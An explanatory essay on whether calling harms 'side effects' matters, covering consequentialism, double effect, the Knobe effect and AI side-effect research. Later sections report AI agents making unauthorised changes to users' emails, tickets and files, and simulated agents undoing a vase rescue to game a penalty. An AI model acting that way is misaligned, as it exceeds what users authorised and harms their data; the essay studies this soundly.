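# Side effects, effects and inaction: judging a technology by all its consequences

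## The argument and the terms it uses

Nearly every technology that does some good also does some harm. Pesticides protect crops and kill birds, dams produce electricity and drown valleys, and a medicine that cures most patients makes a few of them worse. Anyone who has to decide whether to build, fund or permit a technology needs some way to set the harm against the good. One popular answer fits in four lines:

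1. Every action has many effects, and calling some of them side effects changes nothing.
2. Not acting is also a choice, and it has effects too.
3. The only test of an option is whether its good effects outweigh its bad ones, compared with the alternatives.
4. So anyone judging a technology must compare the whole result of developing it with the whole result of not developing it.

Lines 1 to 3 are premises, and line 4 is the conclusion, which more or less follows from them. If developing a technology and leaving it undeveloped are both options with effects, and only effects count in judging an option, then all that remains is to compare the two sets of effects. Thequalification is needed because "developing it" covers many different courses, such as doing so this year or in twenty years, with safeguards or without. But pointing this out does little to weaken the argument, so someone who disagrees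 with the conclusion needs to reject a premise.

### Where the first premise comes from

The best-known wording of premise 1 comes from John Sterman, a management professor at MIT. His field, system dynamics, uses computer models to study systems in which the results of a decision change the situation the decision-maker faces next. In *All models are wrong*, a prize lecture, Sterman (2002) wrote, "There are no side effects—only effects." According to Sterman, people take credit for the effects they foresaw and like, which they call the main effects, and use "side effects" for those they failed to foresee and that hurt them.

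Sterman objects to labels that let people blame the world for bad results they helped cause. He imagines a doctor who reports that a patient was responding well to treatment but died from unanticipated side effects, as though the death were separate from the treatment. His real example is Cisco, the network equipment maker, which blamed a $2.2 billion inventory write-off and mass layoffs on the economy. Sterman cites research that traces much of the trouble to Cisco's own production planning, pricing and credit terms.

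Sterman (2001), an earlier article in *System Dynamics Modeling*, has a table of policies that went wrong in this way. Smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes smoked more of them and took longer drags, and so took in more carcinogens. Fire services that put out every small forest fire let dead wood pile up, which later fed bigger fires. In these cases the side effect defeats the purpose of the policy, which makes it hard to separate "the effect" from "the side effects".

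In the same article Sterman quotes a bumper sticker from the 1960s, "You can't do just one thing." The ecologist Garrett Hardin published a nearly identical line in 1963 and repeated it for decades: "We can never do merely one thing." In *An Ecolate View of the Human Predicament*, Hardin illustrates it with the Aswan High Dam in Egypt. The dam provided the extra water and electricity its engineers wanted, but it also held back the silt that the Nile's floods used to carry. By Hardin's account, the sardine population that had fed on the silt fell by 97 percent, the sea began to erode the delta, and farmers would soon have to buy fertilizer to replace what the river used to bring for free. Year-round irrigation also suited the snails that carry schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

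This is good evidence for premise 1, but it doesn't show whether the dam did more harm than good, because Hardin gives no figure for the value of the water and electricity to weigh against the loss of the sardines and silt. Sterman's slogan has the same limit. He concludes from it that people should widen their picture of the system and take responsibility for what they set off, but he doesn't conclude that the balance of effects settles what they ought to do.

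Hardin used the point mostly to warn against intervention. He thought we should ask "And then what?" about every well-meant proposal. In *Ecology and the Death of Providence* (1980), Hardin treats the physicist Freeman Dyson as an opponent because of his essay "The Hidden Costs of Saying NO!", which Hardin reads as recommending that we experiment now and deal with the consequences later. But Dyson's title states premise 2, which doesn't contradict premise 1. We can ask Hardin's question about Egypt not building the dam just as well as about building it. Critics of a technology tend to rely on premise 1 and its promoters on premise 2, but the four-line argument requires both sides to accept both premises.

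### A drug that saves 1,000 and kills 100

A made-up case helps to keep the premises apart. Suppose that a new drug would, each year, prevent 1,000 deaths from a disease and cause 100 deaths among other people. None of the 100 is among the 1,000. A regulator knows these figures exactly and has to approve the drug or withhold it. Counting only the deaths that depend on the decision, each year looks like this:

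| Option | Deaths from the disease | Deaths from the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Under Premise 1, the regulator has to include the 100 deaths in the table. They count as much as any other deaths, even if a leaflet in the box lists them under "side effects".

Premise 2 fills in the bottom row, which covers withholding the drug. A regulator who withholds it has taken a course on which 1,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Leaving the row blank would treat withholding as the option where nothing happens, and approval would then be simply a decision to kill 100 people.

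Premise 3 is that the regulator should decide by the right-hand column. Approval leads to 900 fewer deaths, so the regulator should approve. The conclusion, line 4, is that we should draw up the same sort of table for dams, pesticides or anything else, and read it in the same way.

### Options, baselines and expected value

An *option* is one of the courses open to an agent at a given time, including leaving things as they are. Real regulators usually have more than two. Suppose this one could also approve the drug together with a screening test, and that the combination would prevent 950 deaths and cause 20. That would save a net 930 lives, against 900 for the drug alone. Approving the drug without the test would then be a mistake by the standard of premise 3, even though its good effects outweigh its bad ones by ten to one. The words "compared with the alternatives" therefore matter, though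 people who use the argument in a hurry tend to drop them. A favourable balance shows only that an option is better than doing without it, and an option nobody has considered might be better still.

A *baseline* is the course of events against which one measures an option's effects. If the baseline is withholding the drug, approval saves 1,000 people and kills 100. If the baseline is approval, withholding kills 1,000 and saves 100. If the baseline is a world with neither the disease nor the drug, all 1,100 live, so approval is 100 deaths worse than the baseline and withholding is 1,000 worse. "Saves" and "kills" change places between the first two descriptions, but the gap between the options is 900 in all three. If A and W are the values of approving and withholding and b is the value of the baseline, then (A − b) − (W − b) = A − W, and b drops out. The choice of baseline therefore can't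 change which option is better, so long as both are measured against the same one. Problems arise when somebody measures a technology's benefits from one baseline and its harms from another, or when people disagree about what would happen without it.

Unlike the regulator in the example, real regulators don't know the numbers, so they usually use *expected value*, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the drug is certain to prevent the 1,000 deaths, but has a 95 percent chance of killing 40 other people and a 5 percent chance of killing 1,240. The expected number of deaths from the drug is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 1,240 = 38 + 62 = 100, the same as before, and the expected gain from approval is still 900 lives. But neither possible outcome involves exactly 100 deaths from the drug, and in the worse one it kills 240 more people than it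 saves.

Premise 3 doesn't settle whether approval was wrong if the unlucky case comes about, because it doesn't specify whether actual or expected consequences decide what is right. *Consequentialism* (2020), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, gives a stock example from philosophy, in which someone pulls a drowning infant out of a pond and the infant grows up to be the next Hitler. The rescue was wrong if actual results decide what is right, but right if reasonable expectations do. People deciding about a new technology have only expectations to go on, so the expected version is the one that matters for guiding their decisions.

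### Accepting two premises and rejecting the third

Premise 3 is a short statement of *consequentialism*, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines an action's overall consequences broadly, as everything the action brings about, including the action itself. Consequentialism leaves open which consequences are good, so one consequentialist may care about happiness, another about freedom and a third about the survival of the species.

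This matters for the drug because a regulator might count something other than deaths. Suppose the 1,000 patients are very old and would each gain two years, while the 100 victims are children who would each lose seventy. A regulator who counts deaths would approve the drug, since approval means 900 fewer deaths. One who counts years of life would withhold it, since approval would gain 2,000 years and lose 7,000, a net loss of 5,000. Both regulators are consequentialists who accept all four lines of the argument, but they define "good" differently, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either definition.

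Premise 3 also combines several claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims that the classic utilitarians (Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick) all held, and most pairs of them are logically independent. They include the claims that only consequences matter, that an act must be the best option and not merely a satisfactory one, that the value of the whole is some function of the values of its parts, and that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to any other. A reader could agree that only consequences matter and still give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off. That reader would need to know how badly off the affected people are, which the regulator's table does not show.

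The more radical way out is *deontology*, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the standard example, Transplant. Five people in a hospital will soon die because each needs a working organ, and their surgeon has a healthy patient whose organs could save all five. If nothing else is at stake, a consequentialist who compares single acts has to tell the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, which most people find monstrous.

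Premises 1 and 2 do not determine whether the surgeon may kill one person to save five. A deontologist can grant that the killing would have good effects as well as bad, and that refusing is a choice after which five people die. They can also accept every number in the table and still hold that the surgeon must not kill. They reject premise 3, the claim that the total settles the question.

Deontologists also take effects into account. In *A Theory of Justice*, one of the most influential deontological works, Rawls (1999) writes that an ethical doctrine that took no account of consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". He objects to how utilitarians add up gains and losses across people. A single person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person experiences both. Rawls argues that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society as if it were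 one person, and so overlook that the people who lose and the people who gain are different. In the drug example, a patient who takes a risky medicine to escape a worse risk is making a bargain with herself, but the 100 have made no bargain with anybody.

A deontologist could still approve the drug without relying on premise 3. The encyclopedia entry *deontology* explains that the philosopher W. D. Ross thought people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and doing good, and must judge in each case which weighs most. For Ross, the 900 lives would be a strong reason to approve the drug, though one among others. A deontologist might also point out that the regulator, unlike the surgeon, foresees the deaths without intending them, a distinction that the doctrine of double effect treats as morally important.

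Accepting premise 3 nearly commits someone to premises 1 and 2, because if only effects count, then neither the label on an effect nor the difference between acting and refraining can matter in itself. But someone can accept premises 1 and 2 without accepting premise 3. This is easy to miss when the argument is presented quickly, because the first two premises sound like good sense, and a listener who has agreed to both may well agree to the third.

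The stakes of the argument are now highest in the debate over AI. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies premise 2 on the largest possible scale when he likens building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Some opponents, such as Katja Grace (2026) in *Live disagreements with people around me*, accept the comparison but think it favours stopping. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, instead attacks premise 3 by calling it "deontologically evil" to build a thing that might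 kill everyone.

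## What makes an effect a side effect

In the broadest sense, a side effect is any effect of an action other than the one the agent acted for. Premise 1 holds that putting an effect in this category changes nothing. Whether that is true depends on what people mean by the label, and they usually use it more narrowly, for an effect that is unforeseen, unintended, unwanted or unrequested.

An effect can easily fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. The 100 deaths in the drug example are unwanted and unintended, but the regulator foresees all of them. Around 1990, Pfizer was testing the drug sildenafil against angina, a heart condition, when men in the trials reported erections. Nobody had foreseen or sought this effect, but plenty of people wanted it, and Pfizer later sold the drug as Viagra. The side effect had become the reason for taking the pill, though the chemistry was the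 same as before. Cases like this are good support for premise 1.

### Unforeseen effects

The habit Sterman describes confuses unforeseen effects with harmful ones. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) that an unforeseen consequence may well be a good one. He listed five reasons why people who act with a purpose so often get results they didn't expect.

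The most obvious reason people fail to foresee an effect is ignorance. Some outcomes depend on so many small circumstances that nobody could forecast them, and others could be forecast, but doing so would take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Another reason is error, as when people assume that what worked last time will work again. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't look any further, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Others act because their basic values require it, and take no interest in the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty, and so built up wealth that made them less frugal.

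Merton's last cause is the forecast itself. Marx predicted that capital would become concentrated in fewer hands while workers grew poorer. Merton thought that socialists, by preaching this, had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed down what Marx had predicted. Similarly, if the regulator announces the forecast in its table that the drug will kill 100 people a year, doctors may watch their patients more closely, so that fewer than 100 die.

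Calling an effect "unforeseen" describes the forecaster more than the effect. A fisheries biologist might have expected a collapse in the sardine catch that surprised a dam engineer. And once doctors know that a drug damages the liver, the damage is no longer unforeseen, even though it is just as harmful to the next patient.

Even so, the label matters in two ways. An effect that nobody foresaw can't be in the table when the regulator decides, so premise 1 gives no practical help with it beforehand. Merton's causes also matter for blame. A manufacturer that missed a danger no test could have revealed is less to blame than one that skipped a test that would have revealed it because it was too keen to meet the launch date, even if their drugs kill the same number of people.

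### Unintended effects

In *Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick proposed that for exact moral or legal discussion "intention" should cover all the consequences that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that we can't escape responsibility for a bad result we foresaw by pleading that we didn't desire it, because we chose it along with the results we did desire. So he would not have accepted it if the regulator had said, "I foresaw the 100 deaths, but I didn't intend them."

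Sidgwick still distinguished between what people want and what they merely accept, but he treated this as a matter of "motive". On his account, someone who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a good motive but a wrong intention. By the same definition, the regulator who approves the drug intends 100 deaths, even though the motive is good.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked this definition in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the article that gave consequentialism its name. She thought it was plainly wrong about what the word means. But she cared more about the moral thesis behind it, that a person is equally responsible for a foreseen effect whether or not he intends it.

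Anscombe's example is a man supporting a child who must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. On Sidgwick's view he is as responsible for this loss as if he had simply decided to stop paying. So he has to weigh the badness of abandoning a child against that of the disgraceful act, and he may well judge the disgraceful act the lesser evil and do it. Anscombe thought that once he reasons this way, only expected consequences can count with him, and he can excuse almost anything he does by showing that he expected no great harm. In her own view, people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, and are not responsible for the bad consequences of good actions.

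The example shows that going to prison isn't the same as abandoning a child, but it doesn't clearly show that the man shouldn't weigh the two. If the disgraceful act were a grovelling apology to somebody who didn't deserve one, most of us would probably want him to grovel for the child's sake. Anscombe's rule also looks too generous to people who do good things carelessly. Supplying Egypt with water and electricity was good, but it would be odd if that relieved the planners of any responsibility for snails they knew about. Cremaschi also argues, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, that Anscombe's picture of consequentialism comes from a poor understanding of how utilitarianism developed.

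*The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* traces the distinction's importance for her partly to absolute prohibitions. Suppose there is an absolute ban on causing the death of an innocent person, even when the death is only foreseen. Then nobody may build a motorway, because some people will certainly die on it, or approve a drug that will kill some of the people who take it. A ban on *intentionally* killing the innocent does not rule out either. Without some such limit, absolute prohibitions would make ordinary life impossible.

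### Double effect and the two bombers

The doctrine of double effect turns this distinction into a test. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence so long as he aims at saving his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a modern version by the Catholic theologian Joseph Mangan, who allows an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

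1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. Each drops bombs that will help end a war and knows for certain that the bombs will kill 500 civilians. The tactical bomber is aiming at an arms factory, and the civilians live next to it. The terror bomber is aiming at the civilians, because their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender.

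Both pilots want the war to end, and neither need hate the people below. But only the terror bomber's plan requires civilians to die. If the civilians survived, his raid would have failed, while the tactical bomber would still have destroyed the factory and his raid would have been a complete success. So the terror bomber fails the conditions on intention and means. The tactical bomber passes them, and may go ahead if the factory is important enough to justify 500 deaths.

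The drug also passes the test of double effect. Giving people medicine is harmless in itself, the regulator aims at the 1,000 cures, the cures don't come from the 100 deaths, and saving 1,000 lives is a serious reason to accept those deaths. But suppose the drug were a serum, and the only way to make a year's supply was to kill 100 people and extract it from their bodies. The table would be the same, so a regulator who went by it alone would have to approve the serum. Under double effect, the serum is forbidden because the 100 deaths are now the means of producing the cures.

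Having the right aim is not enough to pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any plausible version of the doctrine also requires people to keep the foreseen harm as small as they can. It cites Michael Walzer's view that they must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to do so. The customary law of war likewise requires commanders to take precautions and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them. A regulator who could have added a cheap screening test but didn't could not use double effect to justify the harm that screening would have prevented.

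#### Whether the line holds

One difficulty is saying exactly what an agent intends. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they came back to life the day after it ended. By this reasoning, he may intend only that they *seem* dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and haven't agreed on a solution.

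Warren Quinn tried to avoid this problem by drawing the distinction differently. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm through it, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. The terror bomber uses the civilians in this way, whatever he thinks about their deaths, while the tactical bomber has no use for them. Quinn held that harm of the first kind can be justified, but only by a larger benefit than the second kind needs.

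Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon object to making an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intention. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory beside a children's hospital. She thought it would be very strange to tell him that it depends on his intention and that he should look inside himself to find out what that is. He wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. Suppose the raid is justified, and that one pilot wants to destroy the factory while another hates the children and is glad of the excuse. It seems odd that the raid should become wrong if only the second pilot can fly that day.

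In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that we can judge from a person's intentions how well he reasoned about what to do, but not whether he was allowed to do it. Scanlon can still condemn terror bombing. On his account, the rules that allow killing in war apply only where an attack brings the right sort of military advantage, such as the destruction of enemy weapons or the death of enemy soldiers. Frightening civilians doesn't count, so the terror bomber lacks that justification whatever he intends.

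*The Doctrine of Double Effect*, a paper on intention and evaluation, replies that the doctrine was never about character. A terror bomber may be a decent man who is deeply distressed by what he is doing, and his act is still impermissible. If our verdict on the act stays the same however good his attitude is, it can't be a judgement of his attitude.

This reply works against anyone who confuses intentions with feelings, but I doubt that Scanlon does.

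 He can reach the same verdict on the regretful bomber by pointing to the missing military advantage, without mentioning what the man intended.

A better defence of the distinction comes from Michael Bratman, who used the two bombers in 1987 to explain what intentions do. If the first bombs hit the factory but miss the civilians, the terror bomber will come back for another pass and the tactical bomber won't. So an intention is partly a fact about what somebody will do next. In technology, suppose two companies sell equally addictive games, one because it makes its money from addiction and the other because it hasn't found a way to make its game less addictive. The games have identical effects until someone invents a fix, but will probably have very different ones afterwards, because the second company wants to use the fix and the first doesn't.

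### Unwelcome effects

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) tested how people outside philosophy use the word "intentionally". He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits. The vice-president adds that the program will also harm the environment in one story, and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed or helped as predicted.

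The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories. But 82 percent of people who read the harm story said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read the help story said he had helped it intentionally.

To check that this result didn't just reflect how people see corporations, Knobe ran a second experiment. He gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. In one version, his order puts them in the line of fire, and 77 percent said he did so intentionally. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire, and 30 percent said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people on average gave the harmful agents 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

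These were small samples from one city, but the result has replicated well. Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 people in *Many Labs 2* (2018), a project that re-ran 28 psychology studies in many countries. They found a gap of about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original.

Sterman complained about how people judge their own decisions. Knobe's readers were judging somebody else, and they did the opposite. They held the chairman responsible for the bad effect but gave him hardly any credit for the good one, so they agreed with Sidgwick about harm but not about help.

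This is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, which needs us to settle what an agent intended before we use the answer to judge the act. If people decide what was intentional partly by how bad they think it was, the reasoning may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. When someone turns it away from five workmen towards one, we say that the one man's death was a side effect. When someone turns it away from a rare wildflower towards one workman, we may be inclined to say that he meant to kill the man. Neither needed the workman to die, so the different descriptions seem to come from our disapproval.

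How much this finding damages double effect depends on what explains it. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. If moral judgement is part of that concept, double effect has a serious problem. But Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional mainly to convey that the chairman is to blame, since "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. Knobe noted in his reply that they accepted his finding about how people use the word but questioned what it shows about the concept. A defender of double effect can also avoid the word "intentional" and ask whether the plan would have failed if the harm hadn't happened. The chairman's program would have made just as much money without harming the environment, so by that test the harm was a side effect,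 even if he deserves blame for it.

Whether an effect is welcome matters to a decision, but the regulator has already accounted for that by counting a death as a loss in the table. Calling the death a side effect as well adds no information. The label can also hide whose wishes it reflects. The people who lose a valley to a dam and the people who get its electricity may well disagree about which effect is unwelcome.

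### Unrequested effects

Researchers who build AI agents encountered side effects as an engineering problem. An agent is a program that chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, described a robot whose task is to move a box across a room, with a vase in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't lower it, so the robot will knock the vase over to save a second. The designers can add a rule about vases, but then they need rules for lamps, cats and everything else in the room.

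The researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary reward for the task, which depends on the current state of the world sₜ and the agent's action aₜ. The designers compare the resulting state, sₜ₊₁, with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

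Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward by walking round the vase, and a broken vase counts as a distance of 0.1. If β is above 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the point saved. Suppose another robot earns 100 points for making an omelette, and the broken eggs also count as a distance of 0.1. That robot will break the eggs as long as β is below 1,000. The formula doesn't distinguish the vase as a side effect from the eggs as part of the task. It penalises both changes equally, and when β is between 10 and 1,000, only the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

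#### Three baselines and a vase

In the drug example, the choice of baseline didn't affect which option was better, but it can when the penalty is based on distance from the baseline. Suppose two outcomes are at 4 and 10 on some scale. The outcome at 4 is closer to a baseline of 0, while the outcome at 10 is closer to a baseline of 12. So the designers' choice of baseline can change what the agent does.

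Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated world with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it alone.

With a *starting-state* baseline, the designers compare the world with how it was when the agent began. The vase was whole then and can't be restored once broken, so the agent takes it off the belt and leaves it off. But the same baseline goes wrong in a second simulated world, where the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to walk to the other side of the room, but because eating the sushi is also irreversible, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

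An *inaction* baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase would have broken, so once the agent has rescued it, the world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays whole. If the penalty for this is 1 point a step for 20 steps, an agent that leaves the vase safe ends up with 50 − 20 = 30 points. One that collects its 50 points, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break after 4 steps ends up with 50 − 4 = 46. The agent therefore learns to undo its rescue, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

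A *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of only its latest action. The agent loses 1 point, once, for taking the vase off the belt, which leaves it with 49. From then on, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, and putting it back would count as a new change and lose the agent another point, so the agent leaves it off the belt.

The results for one of the main penalties tested, a version of relative reachability that also puts a small price on reversible changes, were as follows:

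| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Sushi on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Rescues the vase | Takes the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | Rescues the vase, then lets it break | Leaves the sushi alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Rescues the vase | Leaves the sushi alone |

Even the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole when the two states are compared. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted on that step, so the agent never receives a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore ran the world forward both with and without the agent's action, had the agent do nothing afterward in either case, and compared the two futures.

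The measure of distance matters too. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, the first irreversible change brings the maximum penalty, and after breaking one vase the agent can break ninety-nine more without adding to it. *Relative reachability* avoids this by measuring how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averaging the losses. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2019, *attainable utility*, which tracks how far an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

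These experiments all used tiny grids and a perfect simulator to compute the baselines. The experimenters also chose β for each penalty by checking which value produced the behaviour they wanted, which designers can't easily do when they don't know in advance what might go wrong. Doing nothing is also sometimes a terrible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it isn't penalised for spilling coffee over the seats. In 2020, Turner and colleagues used attainable utility in larger simulated worlds, but those were still much simpler than an office or a hospital.

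#### From penalties to permissions

Most agents that people now use are language models with access to email, files and other software, and much of the recent research on them concerns what the user authorised. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects older research on side effects and reversibility with present-day safeguards such as Progent, which gives each use of a tool only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that would be hard to reverse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts deleting files, overwriting data or sending unintended messages as a destructive side effect when an agent does it as a by-product of pursuing a legitimate goal.

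*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts as "collateral damage" every change an agent makes to a simulated set of emails, calendars and support tickets, except for changes the user authorised and a few bookkeeping entries. If a user asks the agent to answer a customer's email and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment is collateral damage, even if the user's colleagues would have found it helpful.

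Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because some tasks could count as successful whatever the agent did. In those tasks the request was ambiguous, for instance because two emails fitted the description of the one to forward, and the agent was supposed to ask before acting. On the tasks with a clear request, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

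Success rates were also a poor guide to restraint. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, in roughly 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. On a smaller set of tasks, instructing three models to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent, but had the side effect of lowering task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

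Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, looked for actual damage by coding agents. Four strong models, among them GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95 percent of 150 tasks, but only 37 percent without causing the particular harm the researchers were checking for. The researchers built the tasks by rewording ordinary requests until a weaker agent did some harm, and kept the 150 that their judges rated highest. The results show that stronger models also do harm on many of these tasks, but because the tasks were chosen this way, they don't show how often such agents do damage in everyday use.

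In one of these tasks, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add the same material twice when run again. An agent wrote a script that empties the first file after copying it, which the user never asked for and would probably be furious about. Emptying the file was how the script avoided adding the material twice, so by the test for the two bombers it was a means. An effect can therefore be a side effect in the sense that nobody requested it, but not in the sense that matters for double effect.

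### Predicting outcomes and judging agents

"There are only effects" is sound advice for someone trying to predict what a technology will do. The 100 deaths belong in the regulator's table whether or not anyone intended, wanted or asked for them. If nobody foresaw them, the table is faulty. Intentions can help with the prediction, as they do with the company that profits from addiction, but only because they point to further effects, which also belong in the table.

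Judging the people who act is a separate question, and even a consequentialist can blame the manufacturer that skipped the test more than the one that couldn't have known, since blaming careless people may make them more careful. The harder disagreement is over what people may do, and the serum is the clearest case. Someone who says that the serum and the drug are equally acceptable because both save 1,000 people and kill 100 is relying on premise 3, not premise 1.

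## When doing nothing is a choice

According to premise 2, a regulator can't escape responsibility for what happens by declining to decide. The psychologist and philosopher William James argued something similar about religion in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He called a decision between two possibilities an "option", and said an option is *forced* when there is no third possibility. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because you can stay at home. But the choice to "accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because anyone who doesn't accept the truth goes without it.

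James was arguing against people who thought we should suspend judgement about religion until we have enough evidence. If religion is true and believing it does us good, the sceptic who waits misses that good as surely as the atheist does. James compared the sceptic to a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he isn't sure she will be an angel once they are married. The man loses his chance with her as decisively as if he had married someone else.

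But he is still single, which he wouldn't be if he had married someone else. Not deciding has the same result as one of the answers only for the particular good at stake. James allowed for this by calling religion a forced option only "so far as that good goes".

Rewording a decision can also easily turn it into a forced one. According to *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton course notes on James's lecture, any choice between doing something now and not doing it now is forced. "Approve the drug today or don't" is therefore forced, while "approve the drug or ban it for good" isn't, because the regulator could ask for another trial. So a forced option need not be urgent. James thought scientists could usually wait, since most people lose nothing by having no theory of X-rays. Waiting does more harm in the regulator's case, because 1,000 people a year are dying.

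The law can determine whether a regulator's inaction blocks a product or allows it. A new medicine normally stays off the market until a regulator approves it, so a regulator who never replies has in effect refused. In the United States, companies can sell most dietary supplements without approval, and the regulator has to act to get a dangerous one off the shelves, so doing nothing allows it to stay on sale.

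### Choosing by inaction

*Inaction* means not carrying out a particular act, whatever else the person does. It is a choice only if an alternative is available, and the person knows about it and controls whether to take it. Doctors in 1900 didn't give their patients penicillin, but they didn't choose to withhold it, because nobody had any. A regulator hasn't decided to withhold a drug if the application went to the wrong address. And a junior assessor who wants to approve the drug but has no power to sign hasn't chosen the deaths that follow when her boss turns it down.

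Ignorance isn't always an excuse for doing nothing. An official who stops opening the post because it often contains difficult decisions has also made a choice, though they made it earlier and without knowing exactly which decisions they would miss.

If the application gets lost, the 1,000 patients die just as they would after a refusal, though nobody chose that outcome. Premise 2 therefore combines two claims, that inaction has effects and that it is a choice. The regulator's table depends only on the claim about effects. Holding the regulator responsible for the bottom row also requires the claim about choice. That claim is harder to support for large groups. When people say a society chose not to develop a technology, often no person or body had that decision to make. Thousands of companies, funders and voters each controlled a small part of the result, and most never thought about it.

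A drug may stay off the market this year because a regulator refused it, postponed the decision, or never considered it, and each case calls for a different criticism. A regulator who refused after reading the evidence can give reasons, which critics can test. One who postponed the decision should be able to name something she expects to learn by waiting. If nobody ever considered the drug, there are no reasons to examine, so critics should look at the procedure that let the application go unreviewed.

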